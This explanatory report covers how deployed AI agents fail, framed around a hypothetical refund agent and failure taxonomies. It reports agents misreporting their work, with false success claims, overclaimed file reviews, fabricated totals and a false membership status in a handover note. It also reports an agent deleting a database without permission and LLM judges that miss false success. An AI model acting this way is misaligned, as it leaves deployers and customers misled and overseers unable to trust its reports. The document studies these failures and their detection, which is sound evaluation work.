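# How AI agents fail in production, and how deployers decide whether an agent is ready for high-stakes work

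## What production agents do and what makes a failure silent, loud or safe

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, which read or change things outside the model. Companies and private users now run agents in production, meaning on live systems with real customers, records and money, where an agent can send a payment or erase a file by mistake. Some of these mistakes go unnoticed for weeks. Others set off an alarm within minutes, and some do little harm because there is a spending limit or a backup. Deployers, the organisations and people who use agents and are responsible for what the agents do, have to judge which kind of failure to expect before they give an agent work where errors could do serious harm.

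### How an agent works

The model only produces text. Ordinary software, called the harness, sends the model its task and a list of the tools it may use. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a structured request to do something such as look up an order or pay $80 to a card. The harness checks the call against the agent's permissions, runs it on the real system and adds the result to the text the model receives next. The model then writes another call or a closing message, and the loop continues until the task ends.

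Engineers call the full record of messages, calls and results the trajectory. The environment state is what the order database and the payment system actually hold once the run is over. A trajectory can end with a message confirming a refund that the payment system never made, a mismatch called false success.

A company can change an agent's model while keeping its harness, or the reverse. OpenAI's Dots, personal agents inside ChatGPT, browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects. OpenAI now routes their tasks to different underlying models, some much cheaper to run than its largest, according to Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). In December 2026 OpenAI opened Dots, previously available only with a $100 plan, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Their main rival, Meta's Muse, runs on a dedicated virtual machine (a simulated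 computer) with its own browser, and users decide how much access to give it, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reported that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up Muse accounts in a month and a half.

A person who gets a bad answer from an ordinary chatbot can ignore it, but an agent takes actions itself, often several before anyone looks. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot repeatedly sent a journalist declarations of love in 2023, the journalist could close the window. A company founder whose database a coding agent deleted in 2025 learned of the deletion only once it was complete. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied 695 publicly reported incidents and concluded that what people can know, see, stop and undo depends heavily on how much the agent does between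 the points where a person is involved. The deployer decides this when setting up the agent, so the same model on the same task can fail differently in two companies. Public incident collections, however, cannot include failures that nobody noticed.

### A refund agent and its failures

A hypothetical retailer uses an agent to handle 10,000 refund requests a month, averaging $80 each, or $800,000 in total. The agent can read orders and the returns policy, issue refunds through a payment service, and pass cases to staff.

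Suppose the policy excludes clearance goods, and the order database marks them with a code that the model misreads. The agent wrongly pays 2% of requests, which comes to 200 refunds and $16,000 a month. This failure is silent because every tool call succeeds, the order and payment records agree, and the customers have no reason to complain. The finance team finds the pattern at the end of the quarter, after the retailer has paid out $48,000 in error. If the agent had instead refused 200 valid requests, angry customers would have alerted the retailer within days.

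Suppose the payment service switches from expecting amounts in cents to expecting dollars, so an $80 refund, sent as 8,000, pays out $8,000. The agent issues 25 such refunds before the payment provider's alarm reaches the retailer's on-call engineer, ten minutes after the first. The retailer has paid $200,000 where it owed $2,000. This failure is loud, but most of the damage happened before the alarm reached the engineer. The $198,000 overpayment is more than the clearance error would cost in a year.

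In another version of the same morning, the harness blocks any refund larger than the price of the order. The agent makes the same mistake, but the first oversized refund fails, and the agent stops and passes the case to staff. The same happens with the next 24 cases. This is a safe failure, although some customers wait a day for their money.

### Signal and loss

Two separate questions sort these cases. Does a usable signal reach someone who can act on it in time? And is the loss bounded?

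A signal is usable if the person who gets it can tell that something is wrong and roughly what. It comes in time if someone can still do something useful, such as stopping the agent, reversing a payment or warning the people affected. A loss is bounded if it stays within a limit that the deployer set beforehand and the system enforces, for instance through a cap in the harness, a stop rule or a working way to undo the action. A failure is silent if no usable signal comes in time. It is loud if it is obvious, whether or not the harm is already done. It is safe if the loss is bounded, whether or not anyone noticed the failure.

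| | Loss bounded | Loss not bounded |
|---|---|---|
| **Usable signal in time** | The harness blocks an $8,000 refund and staff take the case | 25 refunds of $8,000 go out before the alarm reaches an engineer |
| **No usable signal** | Wrong refunds under $10, which the harness limits to $500 a month in total | Wrong clearance refunds of $16,000 a month until someone examines the accounts |

Whether a failure is safe is therefore a separate question from whether it is silent or loud. The small wrong refunds in the table are both silent and safe, because nobody knows about them and they cannot cost more than $500 a month.

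The two properties affect each other. Without a cap, the loss is roughly the rate of damage multiplied by the time until someone stops the agent. The clearance error loses about $22 an hour, so a weekly check of the accounts would keep the loss under $4,000. The format error loses nearly $20,000 a minute, which is too fast for any alarm that depends on a person answering a phone. Deployers can therefore rely on monitoring when damage is slow, but they need to set a limit before the agent starts if damage could be fast.

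An average success rate hides these differences. An agent that is right 98% of the time might make its mistakes on the small refunds or on the $8,000 ones. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of standard tests, which can count a formatting error and a deleted file equally as one failed task. The paper defines safety narrowly, as bounded severity when failures occur, and separates it from predictability, which is whether an agent's stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail. It also leaves safety out of its overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would still have a good average.

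### Hard cases

When Replit's agent deleted the founder's database, it reported what it had done. Wang and colleagues quote its message: "I deleted the entire database without permission". That report made the failure loud, so the founder could still stop the agent, look for a backup and tell customers. Whether the failure was also safe depends on whether a usable backup existed, because reporting a loss does not limit it.

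A failure can produce an error message and still be silent if nobody reads it. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a component of a personal-assistant system that could not find a file it needed, because the installation process had put the file in a folder the component did not search. It logged that it was running without its filter, but nobody read the log line, and the system stayed that way for five days. Wu defines a silent failure as one whose error signal never reaches a human in a form they can act on. By this definition, a failure can also be silent when an alert does arrive but has lost the cause of the error on its way through several layers of software.

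Wu counted at least 28 occurrences of this pattern in 22 incidents over eight weeks, on a system with 4,286 automated unit tests. People reading the system's output eventually caught about 70% of the silent failures, while the unit tests caught almost none. These figures don't show how common silent failure is, because they come from one system, whose owner classified the incidents with an AI collaborator, and Wu selected only incidents with a silent phase. They do suggest that an owner with thousands of passing tests may still rely on people reading the output to catch silent failures.

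Mistakes that are harmless only by luck are harder to classify. Suppose that at 3 a.m., when no refunds are pending, the refund agent issues a command to cancel every pending refund. Nothing is lost, but no safeguard prevented the loss, and the same command at noon would have affected hundreds of customers. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues would call this an error that never became a failure. Their 2004 paper, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, which tried to settle the vocabulary of reliable computing, defines an error as a wrong part of the system's state that may lead to failure. Many errors never do, because nothing uses that part of the state or because later data overwrites it. The paper also distinguishes protective redundancy, which designers add to stop errors from causing failures, from unintentional redundancy, which may have the same effect by accident.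 Only protective redundancy gives a deployer a reliable bound on the loss. The 3 a.m. command is a near miss, and a retailer that records it as a safe failure will wrongly conclude that such a bound exists.

An agent that passes every case to staff does perfectly on both questions. It never pays out the wrong amount, and staff can see from each handover that it has not done the job. But if each request takes staff six minutes, they spend 1,000 hours a month on work the retailer bought the agent to do. A claim that an agent fails safely therefore means little without the share of tasks it completes. Deciding which cases to hand over is a separate design problem.

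### What older engineering offers

Computer engineers worked on these distinctions long before language models existed. In *Fail-Stop Processors*, Schlichting and Schneider (1983) proposed building reliable systems from processors that halt automatically on any internal failure, before the failure's effects become visible. In *Byzantine Generals in Action*, Schneider (1984) broke the idea into three properties: the processor halts instead of making a wrong change that other processors could see, any other processor can detect that it has halted, and part of its storage survives the failure and stays readable so that another processor can pick up the task.

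Schneider added the last two because halting alone is not enough for a system that has to produce its outputs on time. Halting is also not enough for a refund agent if it stops without alerting anyone or recording how far it got.

Schneider noted that real processors mostly do not come close to this ideal, so he showed how to approximate it. To survive up to *k* failures, his scheme runs the same program on *k* + 1 separate processors and keeps 2*k* + 1 copies of the storage. For *k* = 1, it needs two copies of the program and three of the storage. Whenever the program writes to storage, the scheme compares the processors' requests and lets the write through only if they all match. If they differ, at least one processor has failed and the whole group halts. More than *k* failures can still defeat the scheme, and no finite amount of hardware removes that limit.

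Schneider put the check at the write because a faulty write was the only way a failure could become visible to other processors. This part of the design suits agents well, since their tool calls play much the same role. A wrong refund is only text until the harness executes it, and at that point ordinary code can compare the amount with the price of the order.

Comparing copies works less well. Any disagreement between two processors running the same program proves a fault, because healthy processors produce the same write, but two runs of a language model can take different routes to the same correct refund or word the same note differently without error. Agreement is weak evidence too. Schneider's argument assumes that processors fail independently, and two copies of one model may well misread the clearance code in the same way and request the same wrong refund. Avižienis and colleagues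 call failures that arise when several components make similar errors common-mode failures. Schneider's scheme was also meant to catch failing hardware, and a mistake in the program itself would appear identically in every copy. The clearance error is closer to a program mistake, since the model is running normally.

The 2004 taxonomy by Avižienis and colleagues defines a failure as a deviation from correct service. It classifies failures by, among other things, whether the system signals them and how severe their consequences are, from minor to catastrophic. These two properties are independent, so a failure can be signaled and catastrophic, or unsignaled and minor. A fail-safe system is one whose failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor, meaning that the harm is about as large as the benefit of correct service. This gives a rough guide for setting limits. If handling an $80 refund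 properly is worth about $80, then wrongly refunding $80 is a minor failure, while wrongly refunding $8,000 is a hundred times worse and closer to catastrophic.

"Silent failure" has nearly opposite meanings in the 2004 taxonomy and in writing about agents. In the taxonomy, a system fails silently when it delivers no output at all, and engineers may design it to fail that way because missing output does less harm than wrong output. Writers on agents use the phrase for a system that keeps producing output while something is wrong. A refund agent that stopped answering altogether would be a silent failure in the 2004 sense, but a loud one in the newer sense once customers began to call.

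The taxonomy also relies on a detecting mechanism that can check whether the service is correct. Such a mechanism can check refund amounts, but it can't check much of what agents do, because the deployer wrote the specification in ordinary prose and left gaps in it. Avižienis and colleagues foresaw part of this problem, since their definition of failure includes a system following a specification that described its function badly. A refund agent that follows a carelessly worded policy to the letter has still failed the retailer, and comparing its actions with the written policy won't reveal the failure.

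The concept of gray failure comes closest to describing how such errors stay hidden. In *Gray Failure*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017) drew on incidents in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and reported that most came from subtle faults rather than components that simply stopped. Their model has an observer inside the system, which watches for trouble and triggers repairs, and "apps", meaning any program or person that uses the system. Gray failure occurs when at least one app detects that the system is unhealthy but the observer still classes it as healthy, a gap they call differential observability. Repair follows soon if both detect the problem, and can begin before users suffer if only the observer does.

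The paper's simplest example is a server whose request-handling module has frozen while its heartbeat module, which regularly signals that the server is running, still works. The monitor receives the heartbeats and reports the server as healthy, but clients get no response. In a case from Azure, virtual machines lost their connection to the outside network, but their heartbeats travelled by a local route that didn't use it, so nobody began a repair until a user complained. Automatic recovery can also make matters worse. One storage server was nearly full, but a reporting bug hid this from the software that assigned data to it. The software kept sending data, and the server crashed, restarted and received still more. When the system retired the server, the extra load pushed other servers into the same state.

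The lesson about monitoring applies to agents almost unchanged. A dashboard that counts the refund agent's completed tool calls is only a heartbeat, showing that the agent is running but not whether the refunds are right. Huang and colleagues recommend measuring something close to what users experience, which for the retailer would mean checking a weekly sample of paid refunds against the policy. They also describe how a hidden fault grows into a problem that users notice but monitoring doesn't detect, and sometimes ends in a collapse that everyone sees. The clearance error similarly stays silent for three months and becomes loud when the finance team opens the accounts.

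The model does not fit failures that nobody experiences as failures. When neither the app nor the observer sees a problem, Huang and colleagues count it as no failure, or at most a latent one. The clearance refunds fall into this category because the monitor shows success, the customer is happy to be paid, and the retailer, which bears the loss, is not checking. Cloud engineers can usually wait for a complaint as a last resort, but a deployer whose agent errs in the customer's favour may never get one.

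Wu also notes that the monitor in a gray failure lacks information, whereas an agent can supply false information. A language model that receives an error instead of data may turn it into a fluent, believable report, which Wu calls "fail-plausible" behaviour. Most of Wu's silent failures were discovered by people reading what the system wrote, and this behaviour makes that check less reliable.

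## When an agent reports success that did not happen

A customer who asks the refund agent for money back sees the agent's closing message but not the payment system. If the agent wrongly reports that it issued the refund, the customer waits for money that isn't coming, and the retailer closes the case.

An agent can report a false success without lying. Lying means saying something one believes is false, and a trajectory does not settle what a model believes. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) therefore defines overclaiming without reference to intent. An agent overclaims when its final response asserts an action or a level of completion that evidence in its own context contradicts. A false success, by contrast, is a report that the outside record contradicts. If the payment service accepts a refund and later drops it, the agent's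 report is a false success but not an overclaim, because it agrees with everything in the trajectory.

In an honest failure, the agent leaves the task undone but says so or passes the case to staff. An agent can also reach the right result in a way that policy forbids, such as by paying a correct refund without the retailer's required identity check. Cao, Driouich and Thomas call this a corrupt success in *Beyond Task Completion* (2026).

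### Comparing the claim with the record

To count false successes, researchers need tasks whose correct final record they know in advance. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) provides such tasks, set in customer service for a simulated airline, shop and phone company. The agent gets a written policy and tools that read and change a database, while a second language model plays the customer. In the airline and retail tasks, the main check compares the final database with the one that a correct series of tool calls would have produced. In the telecom tasks, grading software tests conditions in the final state, such as whether the customer's phone has service. An agent that leaves the wrong record therefore fails even if it tells the customer that it succeeded. But a check on the final state alone ignores the steps the agent took, as *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) notes, so it can also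 pass a corrupt success, in which the agent reaches the right state by improper steps.

AppWorld, a 2024 benchmark, simulates nine everyday apps, including Gmail, Amazon and Venmo, and agents do chores in them by writing code. According to *ProST* (2025), its grading software checks the final database against several handwritten assertions, all of which must hold. Agents can also write "success" or "fail" to a status field when they finish, so researchers can tell what an agent claimed without interpreting a message.

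### How common false success is

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) measured false success on both benchmarks. The τ²-bench data are 9,876 runs from the public leaderboard, produced by eight models including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Of these runs, 1,730 failed. Advani sorted the failures by searching each closing message for set phrases. "Successfully", "has been" or a stated refund amount counted as a claim of completion, while "I cannot" or a transfer to a human counted as an admission of failure. The search found 616 false successes and 753 honest failures. The other 361 messages contained both kinds of phrase or neither.

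| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False successes | Share of failures | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | about 177 | 45% | about 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | about 424 | 47% | about 11% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 15 | 3% | 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 616 | 36% | 6% |

About 6% of all runs, not only failed ones, ended with an agent falsely reporting success. In airline and retail, about 10% did. A deployer may care more about how often a report of success is false. If agents also reported success in every run that succeeded, 11% to 12% of the success reports in airline and retail were false.

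False successes made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 but 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Advani read the Qwen model's reasoning and found arguments for why the request should have succeeded instead of checks on whether it had.

On AppWorld, agents reported success in 75.8% of failed runs (1,425 of 1,879), but this figure comes from a narrow selection of runs. Advani left out two agent designs that always write "success" when they finish, and every run that ended without a status. The two remaining designs made 3,510 runs in total, so about 41% of their runs were false successes. Of those 3,510 runs, 1,042 ended without a status. If all of them failed, false successes would make up about 49% of failures, close to the airline and retail figures. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, which newer models have long since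 replaced.

The τ²-bench labels depend on closing phrases, although a human check of 200 of them agreed in 91.5% of cases. Errors in the answer keys are less obvious. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a results page for the predecessor of τ²-bench, lists known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including incorrect answer keys. Sierra, the company behind the benchmarks, corrected wrong expected actions in the airline, retail and telecom tasks when it released *𝜏³-Bench* in March 2026. Cao and colleagues describe an agent that properly refused a customer's invalid requests and then offered a new booking, which the policy allowed. The answer key permitted no change to the database, so the grader would have failed the agent if it had made the booking. If the agent had also truthfully confirmed the booking, Advani's method would have counted a false success.

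### Why telecom was different

The telecom customers have 15 tools that read the state of their phone and 15 that change it, so they can check for themselves whether the phone works. Advani hypothesizes that this independent verification cut false success from nearly half of failures to 3%, but does not draw a firm conclusion because the data include only one domain of this kind, with 15 false successes.

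Telecom also differs from the other domains in ways that could produce the same result. Its tasks involve troubleshooting rather than transactions, and the grader checks only the final state. Some tasks can end correctly only with a transfer to a human, so agents may offer transfers more readily, and Advani's search counts a transfer as an admission. Several phrases that mark a claim, such as "refund of" followed by an amount, also fit retail better than phone troubleshooting. A fair test would run the same tasks with and without a customer who can check the result. Barres and colleagues ran telecom tasks without a customer, but they gave the agent all the tools and measured how often it succeeded, not what it claimed when it failed.

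### Newer agents

More recent models still report work they have not done. Smyth and colleagues asked twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, to review collections of files that fit within each model's context window. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread, though seeing a single line unique to a file was enough to count as touching it. In 52.8% of the incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete. In 27.5% it did not mention the gap, and in the rest it admitted it. Agents missed 58% of the defects that the researchers had planted in runs where they explicitly overclaimed, compared with 32% in runs where they touched every file. The researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates do not carry over to ordinary work.

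*RUIBench* (2026) found that the coding agent Claude Code claimed completion at the end of 82.1% of the robot-task episodes it failed, and that Codex, another coding agent, did so in 70.9% of its failed episodes. The agents made most of these false claims without looking at the scene again.

Coding agents make subtler errors. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed its work and reported "Done". It had pushed to a branch in the main repository, but the pull request it was supposed to update followed a branch in the contributor's own copy. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), agents typically stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed, and only 3% of final reports cited the time limit as a reason. The two Claude models in that study reported gaps in their work on 68% and 52% of the steps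 they failed, compared with at most 37% for the other models.

An agent's admission of failure seems to deserve more trust than its claim of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared agents' final reports with records of their work. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, but none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure.

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may cause the problem. If graders see a convincing summary but not the work behind it, a model can earn the same reward for claiming to have finished a task as for finishing it, and may lose reward by admitting that part of it is unfinished. They did not test this explanation. OpenAI similarly attributed false claims by its earlier o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful.

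### Detecting false success from text

Many deployers monitor agents with an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output or trajectory. Advani measured how well judges detect false success using AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine one. A detector that guesses scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

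Advani tested five judges with five kinds of prompt. The best score was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when the prompt left out the agent's closing message. The same judge scored 0.63 when given the full task specification, including the expected actions. The three judges that Advani examined more closely gave higher completion scores to trajectories with confident closing words than to those with admissions of failure, whatever the actual outcome. The difference was 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. The judges apparently treated the agent's confidence as evidence of success, but an agent that falsely reports success also sounds confident.

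On AppWorld, where agents write no closing message, the best judge scored only 0.54. Advani concludes that judges took long sequences of actions as a sign of completion. The score is weak evidence, however, because the judges were asked whether the agent had completed its task, and every run in the test set had failed. Half the runs were false successes and half were honest failures, so a perfect judge would have answered no every time and scored 0.5.

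Advani did better on τ²-bench with a much simpler method, a text classifier that counts words and word pairs in the closing message and learns which ones accompany false success. On tasks it had not seen in training, it reached an AUROC of 0.83. It took about a millisecond per trajectory, compared with four seconds for a judge. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 72% of false successes, while the best judge caught 13%.

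Those two percentages are not a fair comparison. The reported precision figures imply that about 7% of the runs in the classifier's test were false successes, compared with about 45% in the judge's test. Even a perfect judge, if it could flag only 10% of the runs in its test, would catch only 22% of the false successes. AUROC is a better guide because it does not depend on how common false successes are, and the classifier scored 0.83 against the judge's 0.64.

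Half of the classifier's flags were wrong. If it performed the same way on the retailer's 10,000 requests a month, staff would have 1,000 flagged cases to check, which would take 100 hours at six minutes each. They would find about 500 false successes, and the classifier would miss nearly 200 more.

The classifier also transfers poorly. Versions trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, averaged an AUROC of at most 0.70, although 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised a simpler version's AUROC to between 0.79 and 0.83. Two checks suggest that the classifier does more than relearn Advani's definition of false success, which was based on closing phrases. Removing the 30 most influential words and word pairs hardly changed the score, and a version that never saw the closing message did almost as well.

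Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, present a detector that compares the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, with those from runs known to have succeeded. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.787 on τ-bench. An LLM judge, which called 99% of runs failures, scored 0.433. In most of the failures in their data, the agent gave up or handed the task back, so the result covers more than false success. The detector's score fell to 0.624 on failures with no tool error. To use the detector, a deployer also needs access to the activations, which companies selling closed models generally do not provide.

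Judges can do better when they see evidence of the outcome. In *RUIBench*, a fresh judge that saw only the final camera images recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. The agents had already received the same images.

### Right result, forbidden route

Checking the final record does not catch corrupt success, because the record is correct. Cao and colleagues ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, four times per task. They then had GPT-5 judge every run, including its own, using the policy, the answer key and the full transcript.

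The judge applied six checks to each run:

- whether the agent's actions followed the policy
- whether its statements about the policy were accurate
- whether it did what it said it did
- whether the data it reported matched its tool results
- whether it respected the customer's stated wishes
- whether it answered the customer's questions

A run the benchmark had passed counted as corrupt if it failed any one of these checks. By this standard, 27% to 78% of reported successes were corrupt, with GPT-5 at the low end and Mistral at the high end. GPT-5's success rate on airline tasks fell from 60% to 44%.

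These figures, 27% to 78% of successful runs, count trivial misstatements and serious breaches alike, so they don't show how often agents took forbidden actions. On the airline tasks, only 24% to 35% of each model's violations were breaches of policy in what the agent did or offered. Most of the others were false or unsupported statements. Mistral, for example, broke policy by changing a passenger's destination from one New York airport to another. Kimi made a false statement when it told a customer that a flight left at 5 p.m., although the tool result gave 11 p.m.

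In another case, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up the account, which showed regular membership, but described the customer as a Gold member in its handover note to staff. The run passed the benchmark because the agent had made the lookup and left the database unchanged. An employee who trusted the note could have given the customer compensation they were not entitled to.

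The researchers checked all 131 airline runs that the judge had flagged and confirmed 94% to 95% of them for each model. They did not run the same check on successes that the judge had cleared, so the true share could be higher if the judge missed any violations.

### Reading the record back

The most direct way to catch a false success is to read the record that the action should have changed. For the refund agent, the harness would look up the refund in the payment service and compare its amount and destination with the agent's claim. Asking the agent to do this check itself is much less reliable.

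Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, tested both approaches on a live service that stores files at several sites. Changes take time to spread between the sites even when every call succeeds. Agents running on seven models had 30 seconds to copy a file to a named site or delete one everywhere. In 56 copying runs with no added fault, 23 copies failed to arrive in time, and the agents reported 21 of those as complete. In 20 of those 21 runs, the agent had read something back. Of those 20 runs, there were six in which the agent found nothing at the target and reported success anyway. In five, it took the successful submission of a transfer job as proof that the file had arrived, and in four, it read the size of the whole folder instead of the file. In the other five, the copy arrived late.

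The researchers then compared several ways of deciding whether a task was complete:

| Basis for accepting the task | Failed copies accepted (of 23) | Good copies not accepted (of 33) | Failed deletions accepted (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | 21 | 9 | 12 |
| No failed call or health alarm | 14 | 1 | 11 |
| An LLM judge reading the trajectory | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| One independent read when the agent reports | 1 | 0 | 9 |
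| Independent reads until the deadline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row contains no errors because the researchers used that method to define success. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, was too strict, whereas Advani's judges had been too lenient, and it accepted none of the 40 good deletions either. Health monitoring had the same weakness as the heartbeats in gray failure. When the researchers slowed transfers so that no copy could arrive in time, the calls still succeeded, and health monitoring accepted 47 of 56 failed copies.

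In a further set of runs, a separate program read the record every three seconds and blocked any report of completion until the record met the condition. If the record did not meet the condition by the deadline, the program waited longer or sent the agent back to try again. Of 112 copying tasks, half with the slowed transfers, the program accepted 109 and marked the other three as unverified. Later readings contradicted none of the 109. The program added 5% to 17% to model costs for the two models whose charges Orzechowski and colleagues recorded. In a separate comparison, simply telling the agents the exact target, condition and deadline cut failed copies from 23 to 8, but the agents still reported six of those eight as complete.

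Delayed effects limit what such a check can do. With a ten-second deadline, 37 of the 56 copies would have counted as late, compared with four at thirty seconds. A card refund can take days to reach the customer, so the retailer must either keep the case open until then or confirm only that the payment service has accepted the refund.

The reading can also fail. Orzechowski and colleagues used a separate verdict, "not determined", when the checking program could not read enough to decide, and never counted a failed read as success. An agent that checks its own work may instead turn the error into a plausible answer. A program that looks up the wrong file or refund will reliably confirm the wrong thing.

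A check also tests only the condition that someone wrote down. The copying test compared file sizes, so a damaged file of the right size would have passed. A check against the payment system would also miss the refund agent's clearance error, since the system shows the refund that the agent reported. To catch the error, the check would have to test independently whether the policy allowed a refund.

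Some tasks, such as reviewing files, don't change any record that a deployer could check afterward. They leave only the agent's report and a log of what it opened. Comparing the two would show whether the agent claimed to have read a file it never opened, but not whether it only skimmed the files it did open. In the study by Smyth and colleagues, in 17.8% of the runs where the agent opened every file, it read less than half of the lines.

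## When a tool error becomes a plausible answer

An agent can report truthfully on everything it did and still give a wrong answer, because one of its tools returned bad data. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, give the example of an agent that reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750. The error arose in four steps:

1. The agent called a tool to read the records, and the tool returned only half of the rows. Nothing in the result showed that any were missing.
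2. The harness added these rows to the model's text, just as it would have added a complete result.
3. The model added up the rows and got $32,000, which was the right sum for the rows it had.
4. The agent's closing message gave $32,000 as the total "across all rows".

A manager reading that message would see a precise figure and no sign of an error. Kaynar and colleagues call the answer a fabrication, which here means a specific answer that the agent states as fact but its tool results do not support. The rows add up to $32,000, but they do not support that figure as the total for all the records.

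Stale records and error pages get in the same way. A stale record has the right format and was once true. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) excludes stale values from its tests of silent tool errors because an agent can recognise one only by comparing it with earlier or dated evidence. An error page gets in when a program saves a service's response without checking that it is data.

An empty result can mislead too, and so can a search that ignores one of its filters. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tried different ways of searching a commercial database for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees, and the service reported success each time. The database's own code, "vp", returned 28,417 people, while "vice_president" returned none. When the size range was written with a hyphen instead of a comma, the service ignored it and returned 160,884 people, exactly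 as many as a search with no size limit.

Li and colleagues then had twelve models answer ordinary questions with such services. In 94 runs, the agent ended up with an empty result. It told the user that no matching records existed in 41% of those runs, and it made up a figure in 12%. Agents tried other search terms in 11 runs but never found one that worked, since the documentation did not list the accepted terms. (The researchers are affiliated with Monid, the company whose service they used to reach the databases.)

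An agent can also act on the wrong value. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), agents reused an invalid value in a later tool call in 42.2% of silent failures, but never when the tool returned an explicit error. A refund agent that reads an outdated price for an order may refund the wrong amount.

### Causing faults on purpose

To find out which failures lead to fabrication, Kaynar and colleagues built a test environment with real files and databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. They wrote 30 tasks with known answers, each with a second route to the answer if the first failed. Software then caused one of nine types of fault at a chosen tool call. A timeout or a locked database cleared on about half of retries, while denied permission or a partial result persisted.

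Four agents attempted the tasks three times for each fault, producing 2,100 runs with a planned fault. Claude Opus 5.5 compared each final answer with the correct one. It counted a run as an honest failure if the agent reported that the data were unavailable. It also counted runs with no answer as honest failures, even though the agent had reported nothing.

| | Correct | Honest failure | Fabricated |
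|---|---|---|---|
| **All runs** | 45.6% | 37.1% | 17.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9% | 55.2% | 25.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.0% | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 26.9% | 5.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 18.1% | 19.0% |
| **Selected faults, all agents** | | | |
| Partial data | 39.5% | 22.2% | 38.3% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 28.1% | 16.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 78.1% | 15.3% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 38.6% | 6.1% |

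Claude Haiku got nearly as many answers right as DeepSeek, but it fabricated more than three times as often. Partial data caused the most fabrication for every agent, including DeepSeek, which fabricated in 27.2% of runs with partial data. The true effect is probably larger than the table shows, because in 84 of the 307 runs where the partial-data fault occurred, it changed nothing, for instance because the result already had only one row.

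Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model. The type of fault explains 6.1% of the variation in fabrication and the model explains 3.8%, so most of the variation between runs comes from something else, such as the task or chance.

### Silent ingestion

Kaynar and colleagues argue that fabrication usually starts when an agent accepts bad data on first contact, without retrying or flagging a problem. They call this silent ingestion. The retry data also suggest that fabrication is not mainly a last resort for agents that have retried several times and are running out of steps. When a fault persisted, agents that retried a visibly failing call at most once fabricated in 20.7% of runs, compared with 7.0% for agents that retried it three or more times.

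That comparison is weaker than it looks because a partial result doesn't look like a failure, so most runs with partial data are in the low-retry group. These runs would raise that group's fabrication rate even if retrying had no effect. The researchers therefore also counted how often agents repeated a call that had returned partial or malformed data. In 554 of 609 runs, the agent repeated it at most once, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication. The other 55 runs are too few to show whether repeating the call helps.

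A further experiment provides better evidence because it varied only what the tool returned, keeping the tool and the timing of the fault the same. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after misleading partial data, 19.8% after an empty result and 16.0% after a message that the data were unavailable. DeepSeek fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and in none with the error message. The message made little difference to the smallest Llama model, which fabricated in 37% of runs with partial data and 33% with the message.

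In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) also found that an explicit signal makes a large difference. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values such as an account balance, but the tool never returned a usable one. They counted an answer as dishonest if it asserted a value anyway or blamed a nonexistent restriction. With a typical deployment prompt, the model gave no dishonest answers when the tool's status field read "error". When the field read "ok", it gave dishonest answers in 45.3% of cases where the tool had replaced the value with "[REDACTED]", and in 18.6% of cases with stale data.

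However, the rate was only 3.5% for results cut off before the requested value, far below the 38.3% that Kaynar and colleagues found for partial data. The models differed, but so did the information the agents could see. An agent can easily notice that a balance is missing from a result, but it can still calculate a total from half a sales table.

This may also explain why instructions only sometimes work. Sethi and colleagues added a rule that the model must first write whether retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED", and dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. Kaynar and colleagues told their agents to report unavailable data and never to invent a value. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but with partial data it stayed about the same (38% before, 40% after), perhaps because the agents didn't notice the gaps they were supposed to report.

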